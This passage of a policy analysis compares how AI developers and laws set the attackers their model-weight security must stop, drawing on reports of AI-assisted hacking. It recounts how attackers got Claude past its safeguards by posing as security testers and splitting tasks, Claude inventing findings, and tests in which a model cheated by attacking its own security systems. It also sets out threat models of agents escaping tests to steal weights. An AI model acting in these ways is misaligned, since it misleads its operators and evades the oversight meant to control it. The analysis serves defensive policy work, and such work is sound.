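In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. A non-state group with unrestricted use of Astra would probably pass Anthropic's skill test.

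Researchers at the security company XBOW achieved something similar with a model that was already public. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that they built a chain of three Chrome flaws in six days and used it to run code on Windows. Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's researchers are experts, so their result is better evidence of how quickly a small skilled team can work than of what an amateur could do.

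### Models that anyone can download

A gang that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, does not have to worry about losing its account and can remove the model's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models, which only their developers can run. On hacking tasks, the two performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

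If the same gap applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough guide, because AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

The gap also depends on the skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's US counterpart, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

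| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeovers of the simulated network, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attacks that ran the attacker's own code, from 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 took over the simulated network about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But it could not turn any of the 41 flaws into an attack that ran code of its choosing, even though the testers told it what the flaws were. A gang that relies on open models will probably find it much easier to move through a network than to write a serious browser attack, at least until the next generation of those models. Anthropic's skill test requires both abilities, so it still excludes most of these gangs.

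A success rate of one in ten can still be dangerous, because attempts are cheap. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 22 would be

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%.

AISI estimated that one run through the simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, which is the budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacker. However, Kimi K3 may cost more, models often fail at the same step on repeated attempts, and a real company should notice an intruder long before the 22nd attempt.

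### GTG-1002 and the groups that followed

The best-documented case of attackers using AI on a large scale involved a state. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but does not set out the evidence for this. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers broke into a handful of them.

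The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking the results and giving approval. People still chose the targets and decided which data to take.

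If AI does 80 to 90% of the work, ten people could do the work of 50 to 100 people without it. RAND's third class of operation, which includes cybercrime syndicates, has ten people, and its fourth, which includes leading state institutions, has 100, so AI could close most of that gap in staff. The true gain was probably smaller, because people had to check everything Claude reported. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, and it claimed to have passwords that did not work.

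GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free hacking tools, and Anthropic reported no zero-days. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that AI saves labour, but weak evidence that it supplies the skill mentioned in Anthropic's clause. The reliance on free tools also means that a state's hackers used methods that a gang could copy.

Many gangs have since done so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all the work. In October, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure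 Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described a ransomware operation that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with people approving the AI's actions.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations. It found that high-risk users now differed from low-risk users in how well they coordinated the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. Anthropic can study only the misuse it catches, and it publishes the most notable cases, so these cases may overstate how capable the typical criminal has become.

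### Criminals and zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular free tool for managing computer systems. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it on many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

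Google had "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals both find the flaw and exploit it. The attack code contained long teaching notes, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of language models. That is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but it is less clear that a model found the flaw. Google argues that one did because the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which language models can spot more easily than older scanning tools can.

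This was only one step in an attack chain, and the criminals still needed a password. But criminals can buy passwords, as Lapsus$ did. If an AI developer used such a tool, even an engineer's hardware key would not help, because an attacker could log in without it.

Two Chinese undergraduates may have come closer to producing zero-days regularly. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how they had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One automated workflow for examining the software in network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Nobody has publicly confirmed how many were real. If a quarter were, that would be at least three in a month, compared with the five exploited zero-days Google linked to criminals in all of 2024. The numbers are not directly comparable, because finding a flaw is easier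 than attacking someone with it. If the students had no state support, they would be in scope for ASL-3 however many zero-days they found.

Attackers seem to find AI more useful for exploiting flaws that a software maker has already fixed than for zero-days. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports on exploit_agent, a system that Google found on an unprotected server and described in November. The system compared old and new versions of website software to work out what each update had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it at sites that had not installed the update. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in without a human involved. The model can use an update to narrow its search, whereas a search for zero-days may have to cover the whole program.

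These attacks don't meet Anthropic's skill test, but they make the test less useful. If attackers need only minutes to exploit a flaw, a company that takes a week to install the update is little better off than if the flaw were a zero-day. The number of true zero-days is also rising. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google recorded at least 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. AI may be one cause, but we can't tell from the totals alone.

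In all of these cases, criminals used AI to find individual flaws, exploit known ones or work faster after breaking in. The complete exploit chains against well-protected software came from tests by OpenAI and XBOW. None of the break-ins was an attempt to steal a model's weights.

### Access limits and defenders' tools

Limits on who can use the strongest models may explain part of the gap between tests and real attacks. OpenAI at first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. On the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its September report covers.

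These access limits probably keep most criminals away from the best tools, but only for a while. Comparable open-weight models follow within months, and criminals can use other people's accounts. One ShinyHunters attacker used a key stolen from a victim's AI account for about three weeks. The limits also depend on the security of the weights. If one strong attacker stole and published a model like Astra, every gang could use it to attack the next developer.

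Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before criminals do. A software maker can have a model check its code before release, while an outsider often has to work without the code. Google uses its own AI tools to find and repair flaws. Astra found two zero-days during testing, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. AI developers can also use their strongest models before anyone else has them. If AISI's estimate holds, they have about 4 to 7 months to fix the flaws those models find before an open model can find them too.

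That advantage is smaller for software that a developer gets from others. LiteLLM's users could not check Trivy's build process, for example, and many companies will install fixes late. A system like exploit_agent can also study each fix. Better code doesn't stop an attacker who bribes an engineer. On balance, AI probably helps a well-run AI company as much as it helps the company's attackers, but it helps the company's slower suppliers less.

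### What software does not supply

A model cannot physically steal a server from a data centre or threaten an engineer's relatives abroad. A gang with Astra would therefore still lack most of the methods that RAND thought feasible only for its two strongest classes of attacker.

AI can help attackers choose an employee to bribe or deceive. Google has seen attackers ask AI tools to map the staff of a company's finance, security and personnel departments, and one asked for the exact model of a target's computer. Somebody still has to approach the employee and risk arrest.

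AI agents can automate the persistence that a long attack requires. Claude kept track of GTG-1002's operations over several days, and the undergraduates' system saved its progress between sessions. An agent can keep trying after a hundred failures, when a person would be bored, as long as someone pays to run it. Even attackers who would once have moved on to an easier target can now persist with little effort.

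Google found that automated attack tools currently give up stealth for speed, and AISI's simulated network does not test stealth. Stealing terabytes of weights may require copying them slowly for weeks without setting off an alarm, so a fast, easily detected agent is poorly suited to this last step even if it is very good at the earlier ones. Google expects the tools to become stealthier. Until they do, good monitoring is probably a better defence against a gang with AI than against an experienced state team.

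Because of these limits, AI does not give a gang the full abilities of a state. But the skill test in Anthropic's clause covered only attack chains with zero-days, the part of a state's abilities that AI seems most likely to spread. The clause had no criterion for whether a group had spies or could enter a data centre. A test based on the combination of hacking, human agents and physical access would distinguish the strongest groups more reliably.

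### AI agents as attackers

In 2026, AI agents themselves got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI now plans for two ways a model like Astra could cause serious harm through hacking. Someone might misuse it, or it might take harmful actions nobody asked for.

OpenAI tested for the second danger by giving models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the tests covered only one kind of opportunity to cheat, in a simulated setting. A developer also has to consider agents that other companies run.

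Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers has no obvious place for such an agent. If a criminal directs it, it is simply the criminal's tool. If nobody directed the attack, there are at least three ways to classify it:

- **As its operator's act.** An agent that escapes from a rival developer's test and reaches Anthropic's weights might count as corporate espionage, although nobody at the rival intended to spy.
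- **As a non-state group.** Agents that run in a leading developer's data centres might have state-level resources and be able to build zero-day chains. A literal reader could then put them out of scope with the ten excluded groups.
- **As an insider.** A Claude agent that works on Anthropic's own systems might have access to machines that process the weights. An employee with that access was out of scope after May 2025, but an agent is not an employee.

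None of these fits well when the attacker is a copy of the model. Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning makes little sense for a copy, which is dangerous because it would be running where its developer could not switch it off.

RAND's classes have a related problem because they use headcount. An AI agent could do the work of ten experienced hackers with no people involved. A security team could fix this by describing how much work an attacker can do and how well, whether people or AI does it. Anthropic's newer policy does not do this, although it counts AI systems as possible insiders.

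Defences against AI agents would only partly overlap with those against human attackers. Bribes and the threat of prison do not work on an agent, so deterrence would have to target the company that runs it. Thousands of copies may attack at once, but they are likely to share weaknesses, so a control that stops one may stop them all. A developer that runs the agents on its own servers can also shut them down if it notices the attack in time.

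## How other companies and laws choose the attackers in scope

Anthropic set the scope of ASL-3 by listing types of attacker. Other developers and lawmakers have also adopted RAND's security levels, left the choice to each developer, or required protection for the weights without naming any attacker. The operative words are short in each case:

- Naming types of attacker: in its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic described measures that protect model weights "against non-state threat actors".
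- Adopting a RAND level: the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked developers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent".
- Leaving the choice to the developer, with disclosure: under the final code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer names "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against".
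- Protecting an asset without naming attackers: under California's SB 53, a large developer describes how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

### What other developers promise

METR has compared the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Between them, these six companies use three of the four approaches. Companies revise their policies often, and the Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI versions discussed here date from 2025.

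Microsoft and xAI name the kinds of attackers they aim to stop. Microsoft rates the risks its models pose in weapons, hacking and autonomy, and promised to protect any model rated high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. It promised its strongest protection for models rated critical, but conceded that security practices for such models still needed work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, aimed for security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information.

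Google DeepMind builds on RAND's levels in setting security recommendations for its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its policy recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company published version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors.

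RAND doesn't have a level called 2+. It placed insiders and cybercrime syndicates in the class of attack that SL3 should stop, so Google DeepMind has added defences against these attackers without claiming to meet SL3. This improves on SL2, but an outsider can't tell from the label alone how likely those attackers are to fail.

OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly describe what they will protect and how. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry, in hacking or in AI self-improvement triggers security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical ratings. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Astra reached the Critical level for hacking. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI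 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Meta planned to let only a core research team access a high-risk model and to protect the model against hacking and theft. For a critical-risk model, it promised such protection only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Amazon promised to prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights and the safeguards around them once the model passed one of Amazon's critical capability thresholds.

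| Company and version | Attackers named or level adopted | What triggers it | State-resourced non-state groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | RAND SL2, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | Misuse risks | Not set apart; "well-resourced" seems to include them |
| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | None; a set of controls | A High rating in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Not set apart |
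| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | A high-risk rating | Not set apart |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | No particular ability | Not set apart |
| Meta, February 2025 | None; protection against hacking and theft | A high-risk or critical-risk rating | Not set apart |
| Amazon, February 2025 | None; protection against unauthorised access | A critical capability threshold | Not set apart |

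Unlike Anthropic's wording, none of these explicitly excludes non-state groups with a state's resources. On paper, xAI therefore promised more than Anthropic, since a spyware vendor with hundreds of engineers is still a non-state actor. But xAI made that promise in a single phrase and did not explain which non-state actors it meant. Microsoft's "most" allows exceptions without identifying them. Anthropic's exclusion attracts criticism partly because Anthropic wrote it down, and ranking companies by wording alone would reward the vaguest ones.

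### The Security Goal in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to secure them, but gives few details. The European Commission supplied more in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the code, while Meta said it would not sign. The security rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected.

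Measure 6.1 of the code requires each developer to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The developer must also take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

Measure 6.1 covers insiders more broadly than Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left out employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The measure covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so a developer has to include them if it expects them to attack. A company whose model would be valuable to an intelligence service would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from one.

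The reference to expected capabilities means a developer cannot base its goal on today's model alone. If it expects next year's model to find zero-days in well-protected software, it should already be considering who would want to steal that model. Starting early matters for defences that take years to build.

Measure 6.2 requires developers to meet their Security Goal by implementing the protections listed in an appendix to the code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Developers may introduce these protections in stages as a model becomes more capable.

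Developers must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the code. The report describes the developer's Security Goal, its protections and how those protections meet the goal. It also describes how far the protections align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A developer could use another standard instead of RAND's.

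The AI Office should receive this report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. A developer acting in good faith may submit it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. CSET notes that developers have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

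Developers still make most of the important decisions. Henry Papadatos points out in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and he doubts it would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

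A rough calculation supports his doubt. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Suppose that better security would reduce the chance of a theft from 5% a year to 1%, and that every theft led to the maximum fine. The expected saving is

0.04 × €300 million = €12 million a year.

That might pay for a few dozen security engineers. The actual saving would be smaller, because a theft does not prove that the developer broke the rules. The developer's commercial losses from a theft are probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

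### Models weaker than a free one

The code exempts a model from its security rules if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing the weaker model.

The EU's exemption for certain models and Anthropic's exclusion of state-resourced groups both rest on the idea that some thefts add little harm. The EU's version is easier to check because testers can run two models and compare the results, whereas checking Anthropic's would require finding out what a secretive group already knows. The EU's reasoning also applies if the thief publishes the weights, since everyone could already get a better model.

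The meaning of "inferior" is less clear when two models have different strengths. A closed model might be worse than a free one at most tasks but better at attacking web browsers. Such comparisons can be uneven. Kimi K3, for example, was much better at moving through a network than at attacking a browser. The sensible reading is that a model is exempt only if a free model is better at everything that makes theft dangerous. Developers are meant to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which supports this reading.

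The exemption could also take effect quickly. If the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated for hacking applied to every other ability, a leading model released in January could become exempt from the code's security requirements between May and August. The developer would still have commercial reasons to guard it, and the code would still require protection for the newer models that replaced it.

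### How the EU dropped its RAND level

Two earlier drafts of the code did set a RAND level. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in December 2024 and the third draft in March 2025:

| Version | Attackers to stop | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | RAND SL3; SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects theft by state-level attackers |
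| Third draft, March 2025 | Well-resourced and motivated "non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders | At least SL3 or an equivalent, with higher levels such as SL4 or SL5 as specified in detailed measures |
| Final code, July 2025 | Non-state external threats, insiders and other expected attackers | None; RAND's study is an example of guidance |

The change from "non-state actors" to "non-state-level adversaries" between the second and third drafts affects exactly the groups that Anthropic excluded. A spyware vendor with a state's abilities is a non-state actor, so the second draft covered it. It is arguably not a "non-state-level" adversary, because "level" refers to what an attacker can do. The third draft could therefore leave such a vendor out of the basic requirement, although a developer aiming for SL4 would still have had to consider it. In the final version, the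 Commission returned to "non-state".

The drafters said they added a level because people who commented on the first draft wanted more concrete security requirements. They specified the level they considered appropriate and invited comments on it. They did not explain its removal in the statement they published with the final code, where they mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the drafting as a whole.

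An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, provides some indirect evidence of the reason. It called the draft's security requirements too prescriptive, including the rules on storing model weights, which specified even the strength of encryption and where to keep the keys. It recommended measures based on risks and outcomes, with technical standards supplying the detail where possible. The paper did not mention RAND's levels, but a Security Goal that each developer sets for itself is close to what it recommended.

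The drafters were already moving in this direction in the third draft, where they removed the numerical performance targets from many of the measures and listed flexibility among their principles. Industry kept pressing to the end. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes a trade association that still found the final version overly prescriptive. It also reports that members of the European Parliament complained about significant late changes made without consulting Parliament, while most providers had reportedly seen the full text.

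The level was therefore most likely removed out of a wish for flexibility, though none of this shows that a particular company got it removed. There was also a reasonable argument for removing it, since regulators might hesitate to make compliance with a law depend on a private organisation's 2024 scale. The drawback is that two developers can now follow the same code with very different ideas of a non-state attacker.

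A developer can still restore a required security level. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the final code, requires SL3 security before the developer develops a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers this only as an illustration and warns that the protections may not be enough. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's tests suggest that the strongest models have already passed the eight-hour threshold.

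### Whether the EU wording allows Anthropic's exclusion

A developer that has signed the code could write a Security Goal covering insiders and all non-state attackers except about ten groups with a state's resources. It could argue that it has specified which attackers it will stop, as Measure 6.1 requires. The measure requires the goal to include "non-state external threats", without the word "all".

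One objection is that Measure 6.1 mentions non-state threats without any exception, so a developer should not add one. The ten groups could also count as "other expected threat actors" if the developer knows of them and has reason to think they might attack. If a developer knows how many such groups there are, it will find it hard to claim that it never considered them.

The wording does not settle the question, so the outcome would depend on whether the developer can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. That would be harder than under Anthropic's own policy, which had no threshold for hacking and so let the company discuss what the excluded groups would gain mainly in terms of weapons. Under the EU code, every signatory has to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. The developer would therefore also have to consider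 how much better the groups would become at hacking.

The developer would also have to consider what happens after the theft, because the code requires it to keep the risks from model theft and unauthorised release acceptable. Those risks include a thief publishing the weights, so it is not enough to argue that a spyware vendor has no use for a weapons tutor.

A developer could probably defend the exclusion for a model that adds little to what people can already download, but I doubt it could for a model with the hacking skills of Mythos or Astra. The AI Office would at least see the exclusion and could ask how the developer defines "state-level" and which groups it counts as such. Because the report is confidential, the developer could name them there without the legal and diplomatic risks of a public list.

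This check works only if the developer discloses the exclusion. A company that writes "non-state attackers" in its goal but designs its defences for ordinary gangs has made the same exclusion without disclosing it. The AI Office would have to notice this from the description of the defences, so it needs staff who understand such defences. The experts who led the drafting thought the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

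### US law on the security of weights

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties", which covers all attackers, from employees to foreign militaries.

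California's law requires a developer to describe those practices, but it does not set a standard for them or specify which attackers they must stop. According to METR's template, the developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. It could adopt RAND's levels for this, or choose something much less demanding.

California and the EU also have different rules for reporting thefts. Under California's SB 53, the developer must report a theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If someone quietly copied a model and kept it, the developer would not have to report the theft. Under the EU code, according to AI Frontiers, the theft of weights is itself a serious incident, and the developer must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The EU's rule is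 much more useful for learning who steals models, because the harm from a theft may come years later or be impossible to trace.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. That phrase comes close to naming a class of attacker, and because it depends on skill, it would include state-resourced groups. New York has since agreed amendments that bring the act close to California's law, with a published framework at its centre.

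In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys, covering risks such as insiders, compromised suppliers, tampering and theft. Congress did not rank attackers or set a RAND level, but the department could do so when it writes the requirements. The requirements would bind companies through their contracts, so a developer that does not sell to the department could ignore them.

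None of the three laws makes an exception for state-resourced groups, but none needs one, because none promises that a particular attacker will fail.

Developers now have to satisfy several of these systems at once. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A company could reasonably write one description of its attackers and use it everywhere. It could instead give the AI Office a detailed Security Goal and tell the public only that it protects its weights.

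### One criminal group under the four approaches

A hypothetical criminal group has 15 experienced hackers and $2 million to spend. It has found two zero-days in software that an AI developer uses, and it spends eight months trying to copy the developer's model weights for ransom. Investigators suspect that officials in the group's home country protect it, but they have no proof.

| Approach | Is the group in scope? | If proof of state backing emerges |
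|---|---|---|
| Naming types of attacker | Yes under Anthropic's 2025 list and xAI's wording; unclear under Microsoft's | Probably out of scope for Anthropic |
| Adopting a RAND level | Probably yes at SL3, no at SL2 | No change, unless the state also supplied tools or people |
| The developer's own Security Goal | Yes, unless the developer has made an exception | Depends on how the developer worded the goal |
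| Protecting the asset | Yes, like everyone else | No change |

Under Anthropic's list, the group is in scope as organised cybercrime. It can build new attack chains, but it doesn't have a state's resources and nobody has shown that a state backs it. If a leaked document later proved state backing, the attack could fall out of scope. Microsoft's wording leaves unclear whether a gang with its own zero-days counts among "most cybercrime groups" or is an exception.

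The group's nationality and allies don't affect where it falls on RAND's scale. The group is slightly larger and richer than RAND's third class of attacker but far below the fourth, so SL3 should probably stop most attacks like this one. RAND's experts also expected the best attackers in the third class to be able to use individual zero-days, so a developer at SL3 should have prepared for them, while a developer at SL2 may not have. Google DeepMind's SL2+ includes some protection against well-resourced non-state groups, but it is hard to tell from the label how much.

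Under the EU code, the group is a non-state external threat, so the developer should have considered it. Whether the defences were adequate depends on the goal the developer wrote. The AI Office could compare the attack directly with a goal of stopping teams of up to 20 skilled people with several zero-days and a year to work. If the goal was to stop "criminal groups", the office would first have to ask which criminals the developer meant.

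SB 53 requires the developer to protect the weights from this group as much as from anyone else. But if the group steals the developer's most dangerous model, the developer has probably still complied with the law's security provision, provided it had published a modest set of practices and followed all of them. Requiring protection against every attacker avoids disputes about who the attacker was, but it does not establish how much protection is enough.

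A RAND level is the best of the four for designing defences and for judging them afterwards, because it depends on facts about the attack that investigators can often recover. It adapts less well to attackers who use AI, because RAND counts people. A developer could avoid this problem by describing the attacker's skill, time and amount of work in its Security Goal, and reporting that description to the AI Office. The final EU code allows this but does not require it.
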